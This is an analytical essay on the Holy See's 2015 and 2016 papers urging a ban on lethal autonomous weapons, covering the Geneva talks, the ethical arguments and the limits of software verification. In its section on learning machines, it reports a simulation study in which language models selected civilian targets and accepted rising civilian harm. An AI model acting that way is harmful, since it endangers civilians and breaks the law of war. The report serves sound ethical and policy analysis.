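# The Holy See's 2015 and 2016 papers on lethal autonomous weapons

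## The two papers and the meetings they were written for

In April 2015 and April 2016, the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, presented papers to governments meeting in Geneva to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The first, "The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Ethical Questions", is dated 16 April 2015. The second, "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", is dated 7 April 2016. In both, the Holy See's diplomats argued for a prohibition, on grounds ranging from moral philosophy to the cost of an arms race.

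The two papers are separate texts, though their similar titles and some shared arguments make them easy to confuse. The paper on ethical questions dates from 2015, when Archbishop Silvano Tomasi led the delegation. The 2016 paper is less than half as long and appeared under his successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič.

### The convention and its expert meetings

Both papers went to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which governments ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention provides only a general framework. The rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, five of them by 2016, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. To add a sixth, the parties would have to agree on a mandate to negotiate, settle a text, and adopt it. They work by consensus, so one objecting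 state can stop the process at any point.

Mary Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recalls that the CCW twice failed to deal adequately with a weapon that was killing civilians, first landmines and then cluster munitions. Canada then led willing states to a separate treaty on landmines in 1997, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban prefer another precedent, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons came into general use. Tomasi cited it in 2014 and Costa Rica in 2016.

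The Holy See takes part in these meetings as a full party to the CCW. Its ambassador is called Permanent Observer because the Holy See is an observer at the United Nations, but the CCW is a treaty among states, and the Holy See can join treaties. In a November 2014 speech on the explosives that wars leave behind, published by the Holy See (2014), Tomasi spoke of "other States parties", counting his own delegation among them. The consensus rule gives the Holy See the same formal say as the United States or Russia, but hardly the same weight, since the Vatican would give up nothing under a ban on weapons that nobody expects it to build.

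The parties adopted their first mandate to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Three informal meetings of experts followed, on 13–16 May 2014, 13–17 April 2015 and 11–15 April 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94, including some that were not parties to the convention. Invited academics and other specialists opened the sessions, and government delegations responded.

None of these meetings could adopt a protocol or open negotiations on one. Tomasi remarked in May 2014 that the mandate was "simply to discuss in an informal setting". The chair of the second meeting, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, ended it with a 27-page report. Wareham (2015) records in *Report on Activities* that he had prepared it in his personal capacity, so it committed no government to anything. The annual meeting of the parties in November 2015 would decide whether to continue. Reaching Critical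 Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015) lists the Holy See among the speakers there.

At that annual meeting, on 13 November 2015, the parties agreed to hold a third round of expert talks. They also gave the participants a new power to agree, again by consensus, on recommendations for the convention's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. The Holy See wrote its second paper for this round, after writing its first for a meeting that could only hold discussions.

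### The terms of the debate

Delegations called the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) but disputed the exact definition. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has since used a common one, under which LAWS are weapon systems that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This excludes drones controlled remotely by a pilot and automatic devices whose behaviour is preset and completely predictable. The Holy See was asking for LAWS to be banned before they existed. At the 2016 meeting, at least sixteen states, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom, affirmed that there were none yet.

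International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how war is fought, whoever started it. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction, which the 2015 paper calls "discrimination", requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. For example, distinction permits an attack on an arms depot beside a school because the depot is a military target. Whether a commander may bomb it during school hours depends on proportionality, which has to be judged without a formula.

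Many states have also accepted a duty to review new weapons for compliance with the law. Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, none of which backed a ban, pointed to such reviews in 2015 as a way of assessing autonomous weapons. Delegations that year also paid much attention to the Martens Clause, a treaty clause under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases no rule covers. Neither of the Holy See's papers mentions the clause by name.

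The phrase "meaningful human control" dominated the talks. It refers to the human involvement that any use of force should keep. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate of 2015, 18 expressed interest in the idea. France found it "too vague", and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw the phrase as a positive way to state a ban, because a duty to keep meaningful control rules out any weapon that lacks it. The scope of that ban depends on what counts as meaningful. Several years into the talks, Diego Mauri wrote in his legal study *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that there was still no universally accepted definition. The Holy See's diplomats offered their own account of control in their two papers.

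### Two different documents

Tomasi announced the first paper in his speech to the April 2015 meeting. In the speech, which Vatican Radio published in full, he made seven numbered points and told delegates that "a more substantial document will be distributed". The document is dated the fourth day of the meeting, so it was not among the papers that Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan had sent in beforehand at Biontino's suggestion.

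Mauri describes it as a ten-page working paper, and in a later reprint it fills eleven pages. It has four numbered parts. A short introduction describes military robots and the urban wars in which armies would use them. The second part deals with IHL and finds it necessary but insufficient. The third and longest part lists seven lettered "landmarks" for ethical discussion:

- the effects of robots on human relations, and the danger that people become slaves of their inventions
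- prudential judgment
- the desire for unlimited power
- the evasion of responsibility
- fascination with what robots can do
- control over the machine
- the economics of robotisation

The fourth part concludes that states should prohibit lethal systems capable of escaping effective human control. This demand comes at the end of a document that mostly reads as an agenda for reflection.

The title of the 2016 paper states the demand. The Holy See, Canada, France, Japan and Switzerland were the five governments that submitted papers ahead of that year's meeting. The text takes up five pages in the same reprint and has no numbered parts. It opens with a definition of an autonomous weapon system and three criteria for describing one, goes through a series of dangers, and closes with an appeal to the CCW to prohibit these weapons. When Jurkovič introduced the paper on 11 April, he presented it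 as a reply to the chair, who had asked delegations to state their positions in preparation for a possible decision in December. The two papers probably differ in form largely because they were written for different occasions.

### Ambassadors and authors

The Holy See changed its ambassador in Geneva between the two papers. Tomasi held the post from 10 June 2003 until 13 February 2016, according to his official biography, the Holy See's *TOMASI Card. Silvano Maria, C.S*. The Vatican bulletin of that day, the Holy See's *Rinunce e nomine* (2016), announced that Pope Francis had appointed Jurkovič to the post. Jurkovič had until then been the papal ambassador to Russia and Uzbekistan. He presented his letter of nomination to the head of the UN's Geneva office in April, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of the Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination*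 (2016).

The new ambassador can hardly have supervised much of the second paper's drafting in Geneva. The paper is dated 7 April, and the first Geneva meetings for which his name appears in the Holy See's yearbook of its diplomatic activity, *Le Saint-Siège et les Organisations internationales* (2016), took place on 7 and 8 April. He may well have read and approved a draft before he arrived, but a contrast between the papers is weak evidence of a contrast between the two ambassadors.

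Father Antoine Abi-Ghanem, a member of the mission's staff, attended all three expert meetings. The Holy See lists him with Tomasi in 2014 (under a mistaken date in April) and with Tomasi and a third delegate, Leopold d'Hoop de Synghem, in 2015. For April 2016, the yearbook lists Abi-Ghanem with Professor Dominique Lambert and a Diego Mauri. This is presumably the Mauri who later wrote the legal study, in which case he was writing about a delegation he had once belonged to. Jurkovič is not on the 2016 list, although the statement of 11 April was published under his name.

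The Permanent Observer Mission of the Holy See in Geneva issued both papers in its own name, without naming an individual author. They are also credited to the mission in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, the November 2017 volume in which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted them. Abi-Ghanem and his colleague Stefano Saldi wrote the editorial, and Saldi edited the book with the foundation's director, Alice de La Rochefoucauld. The book is a good source for the papers' wording, but a poor one for an outside opinion of them because the foundation works closely with the mission.

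The first half of the volume consists of three essays by Lambert, a philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium. The longest is about autonomous weapons, the second is about soldiers whose bodies or minds technology has enhanced, and the third offers a ten-point ethical checklist for both. The second half reprints Tomasi's statement of May 2014, the two papers, and Jurkovič's statement of April 2016. The volume does not include Tomasi's speech of April 2015.

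Lambert and the 2015 paper both define a robot by its sensors, its processors and its means of acting on the world. This similarity doesn't establish that he wrote the paper. One book contains both passages, but the foundation credits him only with the essays, which appeared more than two years after the paper and may build on it. His place in the 2016 delegation shows that the mission valued his advice by then, but not that he helped draft either paper.

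### The Holy See among the states

The Holy See first spoke publicly on autonomous weapons in this kind of forum on 14 November 2013. After the 2014 meeting, it was one of five states backing a ban, along with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them during the April 2015 meeting, and Zimbabwe did so before the April 2016 meeting. At that meeting, Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua brought the number to 14.

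These are the campaign's own counts, and a campaign has reason to count generously. Tomasi's statement of May 2014, for example, does not explicitly call for a ban. In it he urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had with blinding lasers. In April 2015 he explicitly advocated a prohibition. Even if all 14 are counted, the total was small, since the CCW had 123 parties in April 2016. One of the 14, Egypt, had signed the convention but not ratified it. The group included none of the states then leading in military robotics.

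In 2015, only the United States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Israel's delegates argued that prudent use might even improve compliance with IHL, and a year later the American delegation cited gains in precision and fewer civilian casualties. These arguments are humanitarian, like the Holy See's own. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom took a position in between. They said they had no plans to acquire such weapons, but none supported a ban or any other new law. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said in 2016 that existing IHL was enough.

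Because decisions required consensus and opinion was so divided, the third meeting could not have recommended a prohibition. On 15 April 2016 the participants agreed instead that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, the kind of formal body in which CCW states had earlier worked on mines and cluster munitions. The group would look for a working definition of LAWS and consider, among other things, compliance with IHL, ethical and moral questions, and the risk of an arms race. On control, the participants settled for the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which Biontino called a rapprochement between the two rival phrases and Wareham called awkward. She also thought the recommendations unambitious, because the group was to explore only "possible recommendations on options".

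The Review Conference set up the group in December 2016. Mauri reports that the group replaced the informal meetings and that its mandate kept the wording about options.

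## Why a machine should not make the decision to kill

The 2015 paper contains three ethical arguments against letting a machine decide to kill, which concern judgment, encounters between human beings, and responsibility. The Holy See's diplomats spread them over several of their seven landmarks and didn't set them out formally. They are worth separating because they rest on different premises, so a technical advance may defeat one without affecting the others.

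### Prudence and the limits of rules

Two years earlier, Tomasi (2013), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, had named the inability of pre-programmed systems to make moral judgments as the most critical problem. In the 2015 paper this became an argument with three premises:

1. A decision to attack applies general rules of law and ethics to a particular situation.
2. The rules don't settle their own application. Somebody has to interpret both the rule and the situation, and must sometimes break the letter of a rule to save its spirit.
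3. A program can only apply rules mechanically.

The conclusion is that no program can properly make the decision to kill. The skill described in the second premise is prudence, which for Aristotle and Aquinas is the virtue of applying general principles well to particular situations. People acquire it through experience, by comparing cases.

The diplomats' model of prudence is a judge, who has to decide what the facts amount to in law, fill gaps, resolve conflicts between rules and interpret vague terms. Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, can't do this on its own. In 2016 the diplomats asked whether it would be legitimate, or even possible, to replace the judge in a court with a machine.

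The Holy See asked, "how could we programme systems that should transgress their own rules?" Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint have orders to fire on any car that crosses a line after a warning. A car crosses the line, and a soldier sees that the driver is panicking and has children in the back. He holds his fire despite the order, because it is meant to stop bombers.

One answer is that nobody should want a machine to be able to break rules. Soldiers also break rules to kill people whom the rules protect, and a machine unable to do that might be safer. A programmer could have it hold fire in any unusual case, which would spare the family without requiring prudence from the machine. But if the car does carry a bomb, holding fire endangers the soldiers, and somebody still has to judge how much risk they should bear.

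### A proportionality case in numbers

In 2015 the diplomats wrote that nobody could reasonably entrust either distinction or proportionality to robots. In 2016 they narrowed the claim to proportionality, arguing that even a machine that could tell combatants from civilians could not apply this principle, because it involves concepts that nobody can quantify.

An invented case makes the difficulty clearer. A program has to decide whether to bomb a convoy of ammunition trucks in a city street.

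| What the program needs | Value | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bomb destroys the convoy | 90% | Weapons testers |
| Expected deaths in a taxi (2 people, 50% risk each) | 1 | Analysts with sensors and a blast model |
| Expected deaths in a block of flats (40 people, 5% risk each) | 2 | Analysts with sensors and a blast model |
| Expected deaths among the attacker's soldiers if the shells get through | 6 | Intelligence officers, with a wide margin of error |
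| Weight of a civilian's death against a soldier's | Unknown | Nobody |
| Point at which harm becomes "excessive" | Unknown | Nobody |

On average the attack would save 5.4 soldiers (90% of 6) and kill 3 civilians. The harm is larger than the advantage if a civilian's death counts more than 1.8 times as much as a soldier's. If "excessive" means more than twice the advantage, the harm is excessive only when a civilian's death counts more than 3.6 times as much. IHL doesn't specify how much weight to give a civilian's death or how far the harm must exceed the advantage to be excessive. The convoy may also matter for reasons other than the lives saved, such as control of a road.

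Researchers have tried to quantify such assessments. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human planner and an AI agent spend an hour weighing the suppression of an air-defence network against cuts to civilian fibre-optic lines. They can reach a lawful balance at first, but it is fragile when uncertainty is high. The simulation counts outages above "legal thresholds" as harm, but IHL sets no numerical threshold for outages, so the modellers had to choose one.

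Human commanders also decide without the missing numbers, so the gap in the table doesn't prove that a machine would decide worse. But with software, a programmer must make the judgment in advance, for situations nobody has yet seen, while a commander could make it with the actual situation in view.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has proposed software to check whether an attack is lawful. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that robots might eventually obey IHL better than soldiers do. His team built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that regulates a steam engine, and tested it in simulation.

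The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with a list of prohibitions. Any match blocks the attack. If nothing matches, the governor checks whether the mission's orders require an attack. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and consults a table to see whether a target of that importance justifies that much harm.

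In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The drone's governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The outcome was humane, but it didn't depend on the funeral, and the same rule wouldn't have protected mourners in an open field.

The table contained the quantities missing from the convoy case. It had five levels of military necessity and four of civilian harm. The designers described its values as purely hypothetical, so somebody would have to choose actual values for a real weapon.

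Tomasi had used the phrase "ethical governor" in 2014, so the diplomats knew at least the vocabulary of this work. In 2015 they criticised "moral machines" without naming anyone. They wrote that defenders of these machines often choose a utilitarian morality because software can calculate how to maximise well-being. But the programmer must first put a number on each person's well-being, or even on the person's value. The diplomats thought that such choices were often ideological, and that people dazzled by the machine forget that anyone made them.

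This criticism applies to the governor's last step, where it counts casualties, but not to the prohibitions, which are not utilitarian and which no military benefit can override.

Arkin doesn't claim that a robot could reproduce prudence. It would only have to break the law less often than soldiers do, in narrow missions whose situations its designers can foresee, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He calls this "bounded morality". It is a fairly good answer where civilians are absent, as on a closed perimeter, but a much weaker one for the crowded cities the diplomats had in mind. Arkin expected success "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

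### Machines that learn

Both sides of this dispute were mainly considering machines that follow hand-written rules. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 work differently. A large language model, for example, learns patterns from a vast body of text, and no programmer lists the situations it should treat as relevant.

The diplomats had considered machines that learn. In 2015 they did not see how anyone could choose which past situations a machine should remember as a guide, and in 2016 they added that even a machine able to reprogram itself would follow rules. Both points look weaker now. A language model can read an order, explain its purpose and recommend an exception in a case the order's writer never imagined, including the car at the checkpoint. Its calculations follow fixed rules, but these are rules for arithmetic, and they don't oblige it to read an order literally. The third premise,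 that a program can only apply rules mechanically, is no longer believable in the form the diplomats gave it.

A model that can interpret context may still judge badly. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three selected civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The average score for the civilian harm that the models accepted also rose during a crisis, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

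Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall did not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. These results can't show that machines will always judge badly. The differences between the models probably matter more, because an army that chooses a model is also choosing how much risk to impose on civilians, much as whoever writes Arkin's table would.

Aristotle's distinction between prudence and cleverness offers the diplomats a better defence than the one they used. Cleverness is skill in reaching any goal, good or bad, while prudence also requires caring about the right goals. On this view, a machine could interpret rules brilliantly and still lack prudence. But this changes the claim from one about how well the machine performs to one about what kind of thing it is.

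### Judging badly and being the wrong agent

Tomasi made both claims in his speech of May 2014, the text of which was published in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014). He said that autonomous weapons would need "human qualities that they inherently lack" to comply with IHL. He also said that technical compliance, "even if possible", would not be enough, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision. Better machines could refute the first claim, which is a prediction about performance, but not the second.

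Mauri makes the same distinction. He calls the objection that machines can't yet follow the law inevitably temporary, and considers the Holy See one of the few states to ask whether removing people from the decision is permissible at all. The 2015 paper's conclusion supports his reading. It gives three grounds for a ban: loss of responsibility, dehumanisation, and the loss of political decision. It does not list the inability of machines to judge as a separate ground, although the paper discusses it at length.

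The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, reaches a similar position from secular premises. He argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its critics admit, but that such targeting would still be wrong because the principle of distinction rests on more than a concern for good outcomes. The Holy See has kept both of its claims. According to WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons*, a later ambassador, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, said that no set of algorithms could replicate human moral judgment and that autonomous weapons could not be morally responsible entities.

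The claim that a machine is the wrong agent to decide to kill could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians in a campaign and machines would kill four. A commander who insists on human decisions then accepts six more deaths. Arkin thinks there might even be a moral duty to use the machines in such a case. The diplomats never weighed this risk. They could answer that software like Arkin's can also block unlawful shots from a weapon under human control, while leaving every decision to fire with a person. That would provide part of the benefit of using machines, though perhaps not when communications fail or when seconds matter.

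### The face of the other

The diplomats took their second argument from Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics begins when one person meets another face to face. By "face" he meant the other person's vulnerability, not just their physical features. Before we reason about any rule, he thought, we experience that vulnerability as a demand not to kill.

The diplomats applied this to war, arguing that meeting another person awakens the conscience and that mercy requires someone who can share another's suffering. A machine may detect the signs of pain and imitate concern, they said, but it doesn't share the pain, and they compared armed machines to psychopaths. They concluded that a war fought by machines would lose the chances for mercy and dialogue that a human presence sometimes creates. In 2016 they explained that a machine doesn't share pain because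 real empathy means feeling in one's own body what another person feels, and a machine has no real body.

George Orwell described such a moment in his essay "Looking Back on the Spanish War". He had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier, but the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and Orwell did not fire. The law would have allowed him to shoot. Arkin's governor reclassifies soldiers who surrender or are wounded as non-combatants, but the law already requires attackers to spare them. The governor has no provision for sparing someone who may lawfully be killed. As Mauri points out, human soldiers have no legal duty to spare such a person either, so the argument has moral force at best.

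Soldiers also bring fear, hatred and a desire for revenge to these encounters. Arkin lists vengeance, frustration, poor training and pleasure in killing among the causes of war crimes. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. People under stress ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations, which a robot doesn't have to do. He cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

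The diplomats replied that a soldier with serious training in IHL and in human values can make war less barbaric. They called this "demonstrable" but did not demonstrate it. Their comparison is also uneven, because they compared a machine with a well-trained soldier, while Arkin asks how soldiers actually behave after generations of training. Dominique Lambert gave a more modest version of the reply in his essay for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation. He accepted that a properly programmed machine might not retaliate against civilians in some cases, but argued that a well-trained soldier could still act as a "fuse" that interrupts the current of violence.

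Tomasi had gone further in 2014, saying that studies of soldiers' experiences supported the view that human beings are "innately averse to taking life", but he named no study. The best-known evidence comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who interviewed infantry companies soon after combat in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall reported that only about 15 to 25 per cent of the men in an engagement fired their weapons, and he attributed this partly to an inner resistance to killing.

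Historians have since found little support for the figure. In 1988 Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of the counts he would have needed, and that an officer who had accompanied him could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Even a reliable count wouldn't prove an aversion to killing, since soldiers also hold fire because they are frightened, see no target or want to stay hidden. Marshall later reported a much higher rate in Korea. If his figures were right, armies can train the aversion away, which is a problem for a reply that depends on training. The 2015 paper does not repeat Tomasi's claim. Its argument depends only on the more modest premise that soldiers sometimes show mercy, which is hard to deny.

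A bigger difficulty is that much of modern war already involves no face-to-face encounter. Artillery crews and bomber pilots rarely see the people they kill, and drone pilots see them only on a screen. If the lack of an encounter makes a weapon unacceptable, many weapons besides autonomous ones are unacceptable too. Lambert conceded that a napalm attack from a low-flying aircraft respects its victims' dignity no more than a robot does. He based his case instead on the effect on the attacker, whose action loses its human content and who can refuse responsibility for it.

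### Blame, intention and authorship

The 2015 paper warns that autonomous weapons could help people avoid responsibility for killing. Because a complex machine stands between the order and the death, the authority that deployed it can blame civilian deaths on a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications, and lawyers can build a defence out of these technical "screens". Leaders who expect to escape blame will be more willing to use force, including for targeted killings. The 2016 paper makes the stronger claim that an autonomous weapon "necessarily" brings a lack of accountability, but it gives no reason why this is inevitable rather than a risk.

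The 2015 paper itself provides an objection to the argument that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. It quotes the maxim *qui facit per alium, est perinde ac si facit per se ipsum*, which means that whoever acts through another is in the same position as someone who acts himself. If that holds for acting through a machine, the commander who sends out a robot is responsible for what it does, and there is no gap. Arkin agrees that a human being must always bear responsibility, and would include scientists, industrialists and policymakers. Existing law also supports this view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the duties that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places on commanders, and a requirement that autonomous systems operate within a responsible chain of human command.

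The maxim closes the gap in principle. Lambert accepted this for crimes committed through an intermediary, but worried that trials would drag on among expert witnesses and end with nobody convicted. Governments could reduce that problem without a ban by requiring detailed records from each weapon or refusing to accept malfunction as an excuse. A court can more easily order a state to pay for a robot's mistake than convict an officer who had no reason to expect it, because criminal guilt usually depends on what the accused knew and intended.

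Intention is also central to the principle of double effect, which permits an act with good and bad effects only if, among other conditions, the agent doesn't intend the bad one. The diplomats wrote that we must ask precisely what the person who chose the target or decided to shoot intended. A pilot who bombs an arms depot may foresee, but not intend, the deaths of a guard's family. If an officer sends a robot to destroy any depots it finds in a district, he intends the general result, but nobody has formed an intention about a particular depot or family. In another simulation, Arkin's governor selected a release point that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might kill people in a taxi. A conscientious officer might have chosen the same point, but the program reduced the expected casualties without intending anything.

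A defender of autonomous weapons can apply the doctrine of double effect to the officer's decision to launch, as armies already do with long-range weapons. This works when the officer can foresee roughly whom the weapon will strike, but it works less well as the machine's choices become harder to predict.

The best reply to the maxim separates legal liability from moral authorship. A company can be liable for an accident that its driver causes, although no director decided to hit anyone. Likewise, the law can treat a commander as if he had killed someone even if he did not decide on that death. The diplomats cared about the decision itself. They followed the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who described the judge as humanising the law, and held that judges, doctors and officers give their actions meaning by committing themselves as whole persons. Mauri concludes that the Holy See would object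 even to a lawful strike on a combatant for which responsibility was clear. This reply saves the argument, but the argument no longer depends on anyone escaping blame and becomes another form of the claim that a machine is the wrong agent.

### Leaders who stop deciding

The last of the paper's closing grounds is the loss of political decision, which extends the worry about authorship from soldiers to governments. Machines act faster than leaders can think. The diplomats feared that leaders, dazzled by this performance, would come to follow the machines until "the decider decides not to decide anymore".

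Delegation is itself a decision, and navies have long let machines control some defensive fire. The American Phalanx gun, which Arkin cites, can search for, track and engage targets by itself, but its operators have made a narrow decision in advance. Letting machines set the pace of a whole conflict is different, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an autonomous system may act faster than a commander can intervene.

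Leaders could also stop making the decision themselves even if a human still fires the weapon. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American military project that uses language models to draft operational plans and test courses of action in simulated war games. Its design includes human oversight, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But a commander who approves drafts faster than he can examine them has given up much of the decision, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent this.

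## Which weapons the papers would prohibit

In 2015 the Holy See's diplomats proposed prohibiting weapon systems that can both kill and escape "effective control by human beings". They wrote that "it is not the autonomy that is covered by the prohibition", and they expressly included automatic weapons that might get out of control.

The rule therefore doesn't cover a robot that clears mines by itself, because the robot carries no weapon. It may cover a simple automatic gun, such as the computerised anti-aircraft gun that fired out of control at a South African army exercise in October 2007 and killed nine soldiers. That gun couldn't learn or set its own goals, but it was lethal and its crew had lost control of it.

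The paper doesn't specify how likely the loss of control must be before a weapon is banned. It would forbid giving lethal capacity to a system that "could eventually, by its own initiative, leave the parameters of action" set for it. The word "eventually" may be a mistake for the French *éventuellement*, which means "possibly". The diplomats wrote elsewhere of a "possible loss of effective control", which supports this reading. Reading it as "possibly" makes the ban much wider, because many more weapons might escape control than certainly will. Tomasi's own version sounds narrower. According to Vatican Radio's summary (2015), he wanted to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control.

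Earlier in the same paper, the diplomats wrote that "completely autonomous robots have to be per se definitively prohibited". This looks like the ban on autonomy that they disclaim in their conclusion. The two statements are consistent only because they defined an autonomous weapon as an armed system that can innovate by adopting behaviour its user neither foresaw nor prescribed. The mission's staff later called such systems innovative machines. An innovative weapon can always escape control, so it falls under the general rule. But a weapon that follows a fixed program can still select its own targets, which makes it autonomous in the more common sense.

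The standard of control is less consistent. The conclusion requires "effective" control, while the earlier passage calls it fundamentally immoral to use a weapon whose behaviour humans cannot completely control. Taken literally, the stricter standard would also rule out artillery, because wind can push a shell off course.

### The limits of algorithms

The stricter standard comes from an argument about software. The diplomats held that people may use an armed robot only if they can be sure it will never do what they have forbidden. They claimed that no software can provide this assurance, because of logical limits that theorists of algorithms have discovered. Together, these premises rule out every armed robot that runs on software, including remotely piloted drones, which the diplomats did not ask to ban.

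The papers don't name a theorem, but the obvious candidate is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to build a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no.

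Suppose we run the contrary program on its own text. If it finishes, the checker must have output "no" when the right answer was "yes". If it runs forever, the checker must have output "yes" when the right answer was "no". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, if a question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no single program can answer it correctly for all of them. One such question is whether a weapon's software will ever issue a forbidden command to fire.

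In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) applied this kind of reasoning to armed robots. In their thought experiment, an engineer whose loyalty is in doubt delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its complete code. A robot guard must detain her if any sequence of signals would make the software send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The code determines the right answer, but no program can enable the guard to find it in every case.

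This remains true even if every run of her software finishes quickly. She could hide a second program inside it, let that program run for one step per incoming signal, and throw the switch if it finishes. Each run would be short, but to rule out an accident for every possible sequence of signals, the guard would have to know whether the hidden program ever finishes, which is the halting problem again.

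These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular programs, and a designer can write software with such a proof in mind. For example, the designer could put a small gate between a drone's targeting software and its trigger. The gate would compare the drone's reported position with a fixed boundary and block any shot from outside it. An engineer can prove that the gate will always do this, whatever the targeting software outputs, as long as no other route leads to the trigger.

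Programmers have completed much harder proofs. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, finished a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. Englert and colleagues want regulators to require such proofs from the makers of autonomous machines, although they think it would be best never to develop autonomous weapons. They concede that the cases no program can settle might be rare and artificial.

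The diplomats' claim that a guarantee is never possible is therefore logically wrong, but it is closer to the truth for the guarantees that matter most in war. An engineer can prove that a drone won't fire when its navigation unit reports a position outside the boundary, but an enemy can make the unit report a false position by faking the satellite signal. Nobody can prove that the drone will never kill a civilian, because nobody can define a civilian exactly in terms of what a camera records. These problems come from sensors and definitions, not from the halting problem.

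Relying on the theorem could backfire. Englert and colleagues warn that a government might excuse a massacre by its robots as a "provably unavoidable exception". The diplomats themselves feared that technical excuses like this would hide responsibility.

### Faults and hackers

The Holy See had better practical reasons to doubt that anyone could fully control these weapons. In 2015 it cited software bugs, viruses and hacking, and pointed out that armed forces increasingly depend on private companies whose security is weaker than a military base's. In 2016 it added that terrorists might recover the weapons and use them.

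The US Defense Department shares many of the papers' concerns about what can go wrong. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed coding errors, malfunctions and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. But the directive aimed "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", not to give up the weapons. The department and the papers differ on how much risk of such failures an army may accept.

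Hacking is also a weak reason to single out autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that an enemy can jam or hijack, and a drone without a link can't be attacked that way. Autonomy does add the risk that nobody notices in time. A pilot can see that an aircraft has stopped obeying, but one flaw in shared software could misdirect a fleet of unsupervised drones before anyone intervened.

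### The three measures of 2016

The 2016 paper has a different definition. An autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and attack a target "without human supervision". The diplomats proposed to describe such weapons by three measures:

- the degree and duration of human supervision
- the predictability of the machine's behaviour
- knowledge of the environment, including its boundaries, the people and objects in it, and all likely events

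The Holy See wrote that human control over a partly autonomous robot can be "significant" if a supervisor can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, all the robot's possible behaviours are well known, and the environment is perfectly delimited and known. Mauri treats these conditions as the Holy See's account of meaningful human control.

It is possible to know everything a machine could do without knowing what it will do next. In his essay for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Lambert compares this with tossing a coin, which can only land heads or tails, although nobody knows which. The diplomats accepted this uncertainty for an unarmed robot in known surroundings, but not for a nuclear power plant repair robot that could reprogram itself, since nobody could list what it might do.

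Mauri thinks the Holy See's concern extends to supervised systems that act too fast for any human reaction. For example, a ship's Phalanx gun follows a fixed program when it shoots down incoming missiles, and the crew watching it can switch it off. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second takes just over three seconds. A sailor may not have time to notice a mistake and stop the gun.

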